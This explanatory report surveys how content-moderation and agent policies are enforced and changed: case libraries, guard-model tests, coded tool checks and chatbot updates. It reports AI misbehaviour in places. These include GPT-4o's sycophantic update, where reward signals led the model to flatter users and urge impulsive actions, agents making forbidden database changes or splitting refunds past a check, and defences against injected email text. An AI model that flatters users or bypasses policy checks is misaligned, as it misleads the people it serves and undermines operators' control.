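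Suppose a woman writes a post describing how her former partner hit her. Of the 16 closest cases, 12 are similar enough to vote, nine for "medium risk" and three for "safe", so the system labels the post medium risk. The platform then decides to exempt factual accounts about one individual that don't generalise to all men or all women. Moderators search the library for affected cases and relabel seven of the nine as safe. The same post now gets ten votes for "safe" and two for "medium risk". No weights have changed, and the new policy applies as soon as moderators save the labels.

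Lu and colleagues tested four exemptions of this kind on a dataset of 50,000 posts, of which 10,000 received a new label. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four risk levels.

| System | Original policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned model that also receives similar cases | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
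| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |

The case library kept nearly all its accuracy, which is strong evidence that relabelling works. The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker evidence, because Lu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on the new labels. The labels changed on a fifth of the posts. A model still applying the old policy would get most of those wrong, and its accuracy would fall from about 77% to the low sixties. The fine-tuned model's result in the table is close to that, so it may not have been retrained on the new policy.

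Relabelling also takes work. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases needed a new label, which would take one person about 33 hours at 15 seconds each. Moderators find affected cases by searching for keywords and for cases similar to a few examples, but the paper doesn't report how many this search misses. A smaller library would need less relabelling but would make the system less accurate, since F1 was 64.0 with 1,000 cases and 83.8 with 40,000.

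An auditor can list the cases that voted on a post, see who changed each case's label and when, and rerun the vote. But the policy in force exists only as 40,000 labelled cases, so nobody can read it as a rule. Each case includes a written reason for its label, but the reason doesn't affect the vote. The networks' weights determine which cases count as similar.

A model's prompt can also contain examples instead of rules. When Majumdar and colleagues tried this on the Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 did about as well with typical past decisions (0.59) as with the written policy (0.60), at 2.7 times the cost. Choosing the past decisions most similar to each post worked much worse because models flagged too much. Most of the examples were posts that Bluesky had moderated, so the prompt for a harmless post contained many similar-looking violations. CaseLaw's library also includes safe cases, and Lu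 and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when one label greatly outnumbered another.

### Does deleting a rule change the verdict?

When a model receives the policy as text in its input, the simplest test of whether it follows rule edits is to delete the rule that a post violates and keep the others. If the post broke only that rule, the verdict should change to "safe".

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran this test in *LPG* with conversations that each came with a list of rules, about 14 on average. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained specifically to apply policies in its input, changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model with half as many weights, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first.

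When the team deleted the whole list of rules, DynaGuard flagged almost nothing. Its verdicts therefore depended on whether it received a policy, but often not on the particular rule. The guard had probably learned which kinds of content usually break rules and flagged them whenever it received any list.

A model with a high flip rate can still be a poor moderator. Qwen3-4B without written reasoning found far fewer violations than DynaGuard to begin with, scoring 26.9 on F1 against 56.6. A platform that never changed its policy might prefer DynaGuard, but on one that often removed rules, DynaGuard would keep blocking many posts after the rule against them was gone.

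On a second dataset, reordering the same rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B with written reasoning stayed at about 77%.

*PolicyShiftGuard*, by Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), introduces a similar test for images, PolicyShiftBench. It combines 265 images and 28 policies into 2,000 questions. A policy for medical education might permit an image of a naked body that a policy for a family site would block. The team paired questions about the same image that had opposite correct answers, and gave credit only if a model got both right. A model that always blocks scores zero on this measure, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

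| Model | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The first three models in the table, all specialised guards, did worse than random guessing on the paired measure because they usually gave the same answer under both policies. GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, so a buyer who looked only at F1 would miss the problem. This explanation fits results in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), where an earlier Llama Guard scored 100 under one of five policies and 0 under three of the others.

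Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs in which the image stays the same and the policy changes, with a penalty whenever the blocking policy didn't produce a clearly higher "unsafe" score than the permissive one. Removing the penalty cut F1 from 76.9 to 59.2. *SingGuard* (2026) uses a related method, relabelling the same item under edited policies, and warns that a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee a new judgment. Developers may therefore have to train a model to follow policy edits before it becomes configurable. This training doesn't fully carry over to unfamiliar policies. PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 86% of single decisions right under the kinds of policy it had trained on and 70% under new kinds, compared with 90% for people under the new kinds.

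The benchmark's answer key comes from a neural-plus-rules pipeline. Three vision models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settles disagreements. Rules written as code then determine whether each policy blocks the image. A platform could use such a pipeline directly, and every edit to a rule would take effect exactly as written. However, it would work only for policies that depend on the facts the models record, and running three large models on every image would be expensive. The experiment can't measure the pipeline's accuracy because the pipeline itself produced the answer key.

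For policies about what AI agents may do, *Jev-Guard* (2026) found that when the limit on how long to keep data was shortened, only one of a model's two outputs reflected the change.

### The same policy in different words

A moderation decision should change when the policy's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both requirements in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using language models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. The models judged records of agents' actions rather than users' posts, so the results may not transfer exactly to content moderation.

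The team rewrote a safety policy in three ways that kept its meaning. One changed the sentence structure, another replaced words, such as "must not" with "is prohibited from", and the last moved the exceptions to a section at the front. Three people checked whether each rewrite meant the same as the original, and the team replaced any that even one of them rejected. The team also wrote a strict version of the policy, which counted any violation, and a lenient version, which counted only clear and significant violations.

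Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each original prompt three times, measured how often the verdicts differed, and subtracted this rate from the effect of rewording.

| Judge | Verdicts that differ when the prompt is identical | Extra changes from equivalent rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
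|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

All five judges responded to the real change, and 515 of the 516 changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. Equivalent rewording had a much smaller effect, with a maximum of 10.4% for any single kind of rewriting, when Gemini received restructured sentences. Moving the exceptions changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts.

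The real change had at least four times the effect of the cosmetic edits for every judge, which does not support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to both with comparable strength. For GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model in the test, rewording had no effect beyond the variation between identical runs. The practical risk from cosmetic edits is therefore smaller than the paper suggests, but it still matters to a large platform. If an editor rewords a policy without meaning to change it, and 3.5% of verdicts change, 35,000 decisions in every million are affected.

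Changing the model can change the effective policy even when the text stays the same. When Majumdar and colleagues gave two models the same Bluesky policy, the models mostly agreed, but some of their disagreements followed a pattern. Qwen3.5 often labelled posts as pornography that Gemma 4 labelled as merely sexual, and it often accepted posts that Gemma 4 labelled as rude. Two members of the team then judged which model had the better answer in these cases, and they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict. The policy doesn't specify the right label for such posts, so the label depends on which model is used.

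### What written reasoning adds to an audit

gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before each decision, which OpenAI presents as a way for developers to understand how the model decides. This reasoning gives an auditor more information than a classifier's score. If the model removes a post from the gaming forum and its reasoning describes a single-player game as multiplayer, the auditor has probably found the mistake. The reasoning can also reveal an ambiguous rule. If the model keeps interpreting "cheat" to include official difficulty settings, the forum can add a sentence to its policy to exclude them.

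*ConsisGuard* (2026) distinguishes two failures. A model's reasoning may misapply the policy, for example by citing an irrelevant rule, or the reasoning may be sound but the verdict doesn't follow from it. An auditor can detect both by comparing the policy, the reasoning and the verdict.

Reasoning that passes both checks can still be misleading, as Jurayj and colleagues warned about tax answers. A model could choose "remove" because the post resembles others it learned to flag, then write an argument that cites a suitable rule.

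The rule-edit tests give mixed evidence on how closely reasoning and verdicts are connected. Written reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's response to deleted rules from 64% to 82%, and it raised a larger Qwen model's paired score on images from 18.6 to 29.8, so it often helps a general model apply the rule it is given. But when Song and colleagues trained their guard to reason before answering, its F1 was 64.6, compared with 76.9 when it answered immediately. Li and colleagues' guard replaces the written reasoning with ten internal steps that nobody can read, which makes it about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. It still outputs the rule it classifies as broken, so an auditor can delete that rule and check whether the verdict changes.

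To test whether removals depended on the rule that the model cited, an auditor could take 200 posts removed under rule 4 and rerun each one twice, once with the same policy and once without rule 4. If 10 verdicts change in the first run and 180 in the second, most of the removals depended on rule 4. If only 72 change without the rule, which is DynaGuard's rate of 36%, most of the removals didn't depend on it, and a moderator would have to read the remaining 128 posts to find out whether another rule covers them. The auditor also needs the exact policy text and model weights that the platform used. The same weights are easier to obtain for a downloadable model such as gpt-oss-safeguard than for one that its developer can update at any time.

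## Company policies for AI agents: instructions in a prompt or checks in code

An AI **agent** is a language model that can take actions as well as write replies. Its developers give it **tools**, which are software functions such as `get_reservation_details` or `cancel_reservation`. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the details of the request, and ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result. A company can put its policy for these actions in the agent's system prompt, run a coded check before each tool call, or both.

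### One refund rule, written twice

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, invented an airline with a strict policy on cancellations and refunds. A system prompt could state the main rule like this:

> Cancel any booking within 24 hours of purchase, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, cancel business tickets on request, and other tickets only if the customer has insurance and a health or weather reason.

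The cancellation tool in their benchmark doesn't check any of this, so everything depends on how the model applies the text. A programmer could write the same rule as a check:

```
def may_cancel(booking, reason, now):
    if now - booking.created <= hours(24):  return "allow: 24 hours"
    if booking.airline_cancelled:           return "allow: airline cancelled"
    if booking.cabin == "business":         return "allow: business"
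    if booking.insured and reason in ["health", "weather"]:
        return "allow: insurance"
    return "deny"
```

The software runs this function whenever the model tries to cancel a booking, and carries out the cancellation only if the result is "allow". The booking's details come from the airline's database, but the reason for cancelling comes from the model's reading of the conversation. If a customer no longer feels like travelling and the model records this as "health", the check will allow a refund that the policy forbids, just as a tax program given the wrong filing status will correctly apply the rules for that status.

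Suppose the airline extends the 24-hour window to 48 hours. Changing the number takes a few seconds in either version. A programmer can test the code with one booking made 47 hours ago and another made 49 hours ago. The airline has to run many conversations to test the prompt, because the model may handle the same request differently each time.

An airline that puts the rule in both the prompt and the code must edit both when the rule changes. If it changes only the code, the agent may still tell a customer at 30 hours that it is too late for a refund, without calling the tool that runs the new check. If it changes only the prompt, the agent may promise a refund that the check then blocks.

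If the policy is only in the prompt, the log contains the conversation, the tool call and perhaps the model's written reasoning. A check in code can add a line such as `age = 30 h, cabin = economy, insured = yes, reason = health, allow: insurance`. An auditor can compare the first three values with the database and the fourth with what the customer wrote.

### How reliably agents follow a written policy

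In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent must handle the customer's request while following the company's policy. It succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. This scoring can miss policy violations. For example, an agent can pass even if it makes the right change without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires.

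A company also needs to know whether the agent handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts has a pass^1 of 80%, but its pass^4 is 70 ÷ 210, or 33%.

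In 2024 GPT-4o completed about 61% of online shop tasks and 35% of airline tasks in a single attempt (pass^1). Its chance of completing a shop task in all of eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%. Deleting the whole policy from the prompt, a crude test of how a model responds to rule edits, lowered GPT-4o's score from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, where common sense was usually enough. GPT-3.5's airline score fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, so it had hardly used the policy.

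By spring 2026, frontier models regularly exceeded 80% on the airline, shop and telecom tasks, according to Sierra, the company behind the benchmark. Some of the earlier failures were due to errors in the benchmark. The *Benchmark* page of a Princeton leaderboard lists problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Sierra has since released corrections. Agents' results still vary between runs on the cleaned-up airline tasks. In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, two agents with similar accuracy, 83.1% and 80.8%, scored 0.77 and 0.65 for consistency of outcome.

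Agents do much worse when they have to find the policy first. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) adds a bank whose rules and procedures are spread over 698 documents. GPT-5.2 solved 25.5% of the bank's tasks on one attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts. Searching was only part of the problem, because even with the relevant documents in the prompt, the best models reached only about 40%. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had raised the scores to 37.4% and 20.6%, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*. Stronger models have come out since.

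Phone calls are also harder for agents than text chats. Sierra reports that the best score on spoken versions of the original tasks rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for text. If an agent mishears a name or email address, it may fail to identify the customer, and the rest of the task fails too.

### Compiling a policy document into checks

Programmers can write a check like `may_cancel` by hand, but a company may have hundreds of rules. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM Research automated much of the work of writing such checks (*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, 2025).

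1. A language model reads the policy and links each rule to the tools it affects. The cancellation rule, for example, goes with `cancel_reservation`.
2. The model writes examples of requests that comply with each rule and requests that violate it. A human expert can correct the rules and examples at this point.
3. A model turns the examples into tests and writes a check, which the team calls a ToolGuard. It revises the code until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.
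4. When the agent is in use, the check runs before each call to the tool. If the check finds a violation, it blocks the call and gives the agent an explanation, so that the agent can change its plan.

The team tested this on 22 τ-bench airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Average success rose from 45.0% with the policy in the prompt to 68.5% with the generated checks. The number of tasks that the agent solved on all ten attempts rose from 5 to 11. Reminding the agent of the policy before each action, without blocking anything, raised that number only to 6.

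The automatically generated checks helped, although they passed an average of only 75% of the 61 tests that the researchers wrote by hand. With a hand-made list of which rules apply to which tools, they passed 82%. Many failures involved permitted requests, because faulty code stopped the check before it finished. The 22 tasks don't measure how much this matters in practice, since all of them involve a forbidden request.

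*LEANGUARD* (2026) measured how checks in code affect task success over a wider range of tasks, using τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Its policy is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Agents made at least 33 forbidden changes to the database without the checks and none with them. Task success was 72.7% without checks and 70.9% when the agent was told why a check had blocked a call, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent learned only that the call had failed, success fell to 68.9%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The effect of checks with feedback varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 6.5.

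The count of zero covers only the rules as written in Lean, so it would miss violations caused by a mistranslated policy. A compiled rule can also miss actions it should cover. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns one-page policies into a few coded rules, checks for such faults automatically. The check redirected one rule in each of three simulated workplaces. In one, a messaging service, the original rule could read the recipient for only one of the tools.

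Langflow already offers this method in *Policies (Beta)*, where a developer writes the policy in plain language and the software generates ToolGuard code from it. A separate setting saves time by reusing the existing code, so a developer who edits the policy text has to generate the code again, or the old rule may stay in force. An auditor should read the code and check that it matches the policy text.

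### Fixed flows with a model as interpreter

A check that runs before a tool call can't correct an agent that never makes the call. Zwerdling and colleagues give this as a limitation of their method, because no ToolGuard runs if the agent refuses a cancellation that the customer is entitled to under the policy.

Even a check that works as intended may leave the customer without what they asked for. The shop in τ-bench allows only one exchange per order, and its exchange tool enforces this in code. In one test, a customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. GPT-4o exchanged one of them straight away, so it could not exchange the other. The policy told the agent to collect all the items first, but the code could not enforce that instruction.

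*PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses this problem with a second language model that follows the whole conversation, tracks what the policy requires next and gives the agent instructions on how to proceed. Each tool that changes data stays locked until this model judges that the customer meets every condition for its use. Code enforces the lock, but the learned model that controls it can still open it at the wrong time.

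Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, go further and take the choice of action away from the model. Their design, which the chatbot company Rasa calls CALM, uses a language model only to translate what the customer writes into a small set of commands. Business logic written in advance then decides what happens. Suppose a customer writes, "I'm ill, so I can't make Friday's flight." The model might produce

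```
start flow: cancel_booking
set: reason = health
```

The cancellation flow then collects the booking number, looks up the booking, applies the refund rule and requests confirmation, always in the order its designer chose. To add a question, the designer adds a step. An auditor can trace each action to a step and each step to a command, but still has to read the conversation to check that the command was right.

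*ADL* (2025) describes a retail-banking bot of this kind that transfers money, checks balances, manages payees and blocks cards. Someone has to define every flow, reply and conversation state, so a customer whose request nobody planned for will need a human or a separate fallback.

Bocklisch and colleagues found that developers needed significantly less effort to build chatbots with CALM than with the older industry method, which sorts each message into one of a fixed list of intentions. The CALM chatbots also handled complicated conversations that the older method struggled with. That comparison doesn't show whether CALM is cheaper or more accurate than an agent with the policy in its prompt.

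### Planning before reading the data

Companies also need rules about where an agent may send information. An airline might decide that passport numbers from a booking may go only to its own check-in system. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) enforces such rules in code. A language model first writes a program for the whole task using only the user's request, so text that the agent later finds in an email or on a web page can't change the program. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the rules before each tool call.

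This protection makes some tasks harder, because the model must plan how to use data that it hasn't seen. To book the cheapest flight, an ordinary agent can search, look at the results and find the column with the prices. CaMeL's planner has to write the instruction for finding the price before the search has run. If the tool's description doesn't explain the format of the results, the program may fail.

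*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that agents using the design completed a reasonable share of tasks on two benchmarks only after the researchers added full descriptions of what every tool returns. The original CaMeL tests needed the same addition. The paper describes this as a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools. But better descriptions wouldn't help with every task. If a customer writes "do whatever my travel agent's email asks", nobody can write the full plan without reading the email.

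### Editing a policy tree

In *Jev-Guard*, operators configure the policy by editing written rules, and a trained model applies them. The policy is a tree of 85 nodes, including 73 end points that each contain rules for one kind of review, such as phishing or compliance with a particular privacy law. The model, which has about 2 billion weights, starts at the top and picks one branch at a time until it reaches the relevant rules. It then classifies the agent's proposed action as "compliant" or "violation", and separately as "safe" or "unsafe".

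The team tested whether the verdicts followed edits to the rules. It changed five kinds of rule, then chose 30 actions whose correct verdict changed and 30 whose correct verdict stayed the same. One edit cut the time an agent may keep data from 90 days to 30, which made six previously allowed actions violations. The safe-or-unsafe verdict correctly changed for all six, but the other verdict remained "compliant" each time.

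On the same rule, the safety verdict remained "unsafe" for six actions that kept data for only 14 days, which either limit allows. A company that relied on this verdict would block legitimate actions, while relying on the other verdict would miss violations. The line `if days > 30: deny` would get all twelve cases right, provided the system knew the number of days.

Across all five kinds of rule, the compliance verdict was right for 21 of the 30 changed cases and all 30 unchanged ones. The safety verdict was right for all 30 changed cases and 24 of the 30 unchanged ones. Editing categories was also unreliable. When the team split a category in two, the model was wrong on all four actions that needed the new distinction. Reversing the order of the categories lowered accuracy from 96% to 75%.

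A separate permission gate controls what the agent may do, so editing the tree doesn't change the agent's permissions. The gate uses neither the verdicts nor the rules at the end of the branch. The team kept it separate so that an investigator can save a phishing email for analysis even though the guard classifies it as dangerous. But an operator who shortened the retention limit in the tree would change only the diagnosis in the log. To stop the agent from keeping data for 60 days, the operator would also have to change the gate's rules.

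In simulated office work, agents completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with this gate and 57 with a general language model as the judge, a difference that may be due to chance. The gate took 1.33 seconds per task and the judge took 4.80. The experiment can't show whether either guard prevented violations, because the checker found none even without a guard.

### Recurring workflows as programs

Many office tasks follow nearly the same steps every time. Working out the steps for an expense report again on each run costs money and gives an agent new chances to make mistakes. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, turn such a workflow into a program. Code fixes the order of the steps, the loops and the variables. Neural networks handle the steps that depend on what the screen shows, such as finding the "submit" button or checking whether the user has logged in.

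A language model writes the program from a recording of an agent attempting the task, even if the attempt failed. The system runs the program, other models judge the result and look for the first wrong step, and a coding model makes corrections. In one example, the task was to give every slide in a presentation a blue background. The first program tried to select all the slides with a keyboard shortcut, but only one slide turned blue. After two rounds of correction, the program edited the presentation file directly and succeeded in all three runs.

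The table compares these programs with the agents on two sets of computer tasks.

| Tasks and model | Agent: average success | Agent: all three runs | Program: average success | Program: all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 26.0% |
| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 38.7% | 29.6% | 48.7% | 42.6% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9% | 34.6% | 53.6% | 50.4% |
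| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 68.4% | 72.9% | 72.0% |

On OSWorld, the programs succeeded slightly less often on average but were more likely to succeed on every run. The gain in reliability was much smaller with Claude Opus 5, whose results already varied little between runs.

The programs were also far cheaper to run. On ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 cost about 52 cents per run as an agent, while its programs cost less than one cent. Building a program cost $5.68 and took 49 minutes on average, so the savings covered the building cost after about 11 runs. Across the four rows of the table, the break-even point ranged from 3 to 27 runs.

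The programs did worse than the agent on tasks that take a skilled person more than an hour on average. The agent fully succeeded in all three runs on 22.4% of these tasks, and the programs on 16.8%. The recordings averaged 158 steps, and the resulting programs averaged 970 lines. The programs often made mistakes when they recomputed values that the agent had read off the screen.

Changed inputs also caused failures. Suh and colleagues built programs from variants of 40 tasks, with changes such as different dates or file names, and tested them on the original tasks. The programs succeeded in all three runs on 55% of the original tasks. They did much better when they read such values from the request instead of reusing those from training. A company could edit the code when its policy changes, but the experiments varied the inputs and starting conditions, not the rules.

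To catch unexpected situations, the system can use a vision-language model to check before each important step whether the step should go ahead. One model interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs but let through 17 of 24 steps that it should have blocked. Another let through 6 of the 24 but interrupted between 9.4% and 25% of correct runs, depending on the setting.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

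People who write coded checks have to anticipate what customers will say and do. *PolicyGuard* (2026) criticises an earlier system whose airline policy checks the conversation for keywords. If the keywords are "ill" and "sick", a customer who writes "I've come down with a fever" may not get the refund the policy allows. *PolicyGuard* instead has a language model read the conversation and judge each proposed action, which handles new wording better but brings back the uncertainty of a learned decision.

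Checks on single actions can also miss a violation that builds up over several steps. Suppose refunds above $500 need a manager's approval, and an agent pays a customer $1,200 in three refunds of $400. Every refund passes the check. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this a cumulative sum violation. A programmer can prevent it by adding a check on the total of recent refunds to the same customer, but only if someone has thought of the problem. A model with the whole policy in its prompt might detect that splitting the refund defeats the purpose of the rule, but if it didn't, nothing would stop the third payment.

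Other cases have no clear answer in the policy. An insured customer may want to cancel because a wildfire has closed the road to the airport. The refund check accepts only "health" and "weather" as reasons, so it will reject the request unless the model labels the fire as weather. An agent that works from the prompt can consider what the insurance is for, but it may then treat two customers in the same position differently. The airline could avoid both problems by sending such requests to an employee, but this would take up the employee's time and make the customer wait.

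*Think Before You Act* (2026) divides policy checks between code and a model. For each tool that changes data, a language model turns the policy into short yes-or-no questions, code, and a rule for when to allow the action. For the airline, code could work out how long ago the customer booked, a model could answer "Did the customer give a health or weather reason?", and the rule would combine the results. If the log records each question and answer, an auditor can find the answer that led to a refusal and ask a person to judge the same question.

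## Changing a chatbot by retraining, rollback and system prompt

A chatbot is an end-to-end system, in which one network turns the conversation into a reply, but developers can redirect it without retraining. If they add "answer in French" to the system prompt, the next reply will be in French. If system prompts worked reliably for every kind of instruction, companies would have little reason to build a separate rule layer. In 2025, OpenAI and xAI each changed a popular chatbot, got behaviour they didn't want, and published explanations that give some idea of how well the different methods work.

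### Four ways to change a chatbot

| Method | Speed | Reach | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Slow, because it needs new training and tests | Any behaviour | Some answers that were right become wrong |
| Rollback to earlier weights | About a day in OpenAI's case | Everything the last update changed | The update's improvements disappear too |
| Model editing | A short calculation for each fact | One stored fact | Related facts shift or become outdated |
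| System prompt | From the next conversation | Every conversation in one product | Instructions affect unrelated replies |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company retrains its chatbots. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses. It then writes its own responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

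A rollback needs no training, but it can only restore an earlier version's behaviour, so it cannot introduce a new policy.

**Model editing** changes a fact stored in the weights without a new round of training. Suppose a company moves its head office from Leeds to York. One simple method treats part of the network as a lookup table. A grid of weights W turns a list of numbers k, which represents "the company's head office", into another list, Wk, which makes "Leeds" the likely answer. If v is the list that would produce "York", the smallest change to the weights that gives the new answer is

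W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

For any other input q, the output changes by (v − Wk) × (kᵀq ÷ kᵀk). If q has no overlap with k, this part's output stays the same. But if the numbers for the company's warehouse overlap with k by 30%, the warehouse's output shifts 30% as much as the head office's. The model may also keep recommending hotels in Leeds to people visiting the head office, because the edit doesn't update facts that follow from the move. Model editing suits single facts better than policies such as "don't flatter users", which affect many kinds of conversation.

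### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was **sycophantic**, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. On May 2, it explained in more detail that the update had combined several changes, including an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

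A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. Training combines the two:

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user ratings

When w is 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. When w is 0.4, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery. The two scores are equal at w = 1/3, and above that the flattering reply scores higher, although nobody has written an instruction to flatter anyone.

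Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. OpenAI uses thumbs ratings in its A/B tests too, so this test was poorly suited to catching a fault that those ratings had probably helped to cause. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

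OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But the document guides training and doesn't directly control the replies, so someone who read only the Model Spec would have misjudged how ChatGPT was behaving that weekend.

OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday, April 27. It edited the system prompt late that night, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm, and began a rollback on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

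Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the edit. The old version included an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". This seemed to confirm an OpenAI employee's earlier claim that the original system message was to blame. Willison later added that, according to OpenAI, the "vibe" instruction had not caused the problem and the edit was a temporary workaround. The comparison pointed to the wrong cause because the edit had partly compensated for a fault in the weights.

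### Why retraining breaks answers that were right

People noticed the sycophancy within days because it affected so many conversations. Retraining also causes negative flips, which are scattered errors that are harder to find and could affect the camera gate.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compares two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both got 78.3% of the test images right, but their answers differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences are split equally between gains and losses, replacing the first classifier with the second introduces new errors on about 5.2% of the images, which is nearly 7% of those the first got right.

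This happens because ordinary training reduces the average error, and many sets of weights reach about the same average while failing on different images. Yan and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty when the new model's output differs from the old one's, with a higher penalty on images the old model got right. In a test with smaller networks, this cut negative flips from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Engineers changing a policy would need to exclude the examples whose correct answer had changed, or the penalty would help preserve the old policy.

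*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* measured negative flips between successive versions of several open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table gives four of its results.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Previously right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions | +2.1 | 29.3% |
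| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K, mathematical word problems | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MATH, harder mathematics | +23.6 | 20.0% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH, harder mathematics | +1.8 | 55.2% |

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. On MMLU-Pro, the models had to choose an option without reasoning first, and Qwen2.5 got only about 42% of the questions right. Most of the answers the update broke were ones the model had given with low confidence. On GSM8K, where it got about 91% right, the update broke few answers. Some of these updates replaced one generation of models with another, so they may cause more regressions than a small round of fine-tuning would. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% in some updates, and more flips where the overall improvement was smaller.

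A developer could keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one seems most likely to get wrong. When the researchers sent 10% of requests to the old model in three tests, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 percentage points. The gains were limited because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. These results may be optimistic, since the researchers chose how to identify risky requests after seeing how well different methods worked.

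### Grok's instructions in May 2025

Editing the system prompt does not change a model's weights, but the model receives the edited instructions with every request. Early on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI edited the prompt of its chatbot Grok, which publicly answers questions on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that experts reject, in replies about baseball, video games and a photograph from a dog show.

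According to Newsday (2025), xAI said an employee had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The unwanted replies appeared to have stopped by the next day. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who had tested Grok, noticed that its replies kept making nearly identical points and concluded that someone had written the response into its instructions.

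A programmer could write a rule in code that limits the response to questions about South Africa, and a separate classifier could identify the topic. When an instruction is in a prompt, the model has to judge which conversations it applies to. Grok applied this one far too widely, although the instruction's wording may have been a cause as well as the model's interpretation of it.

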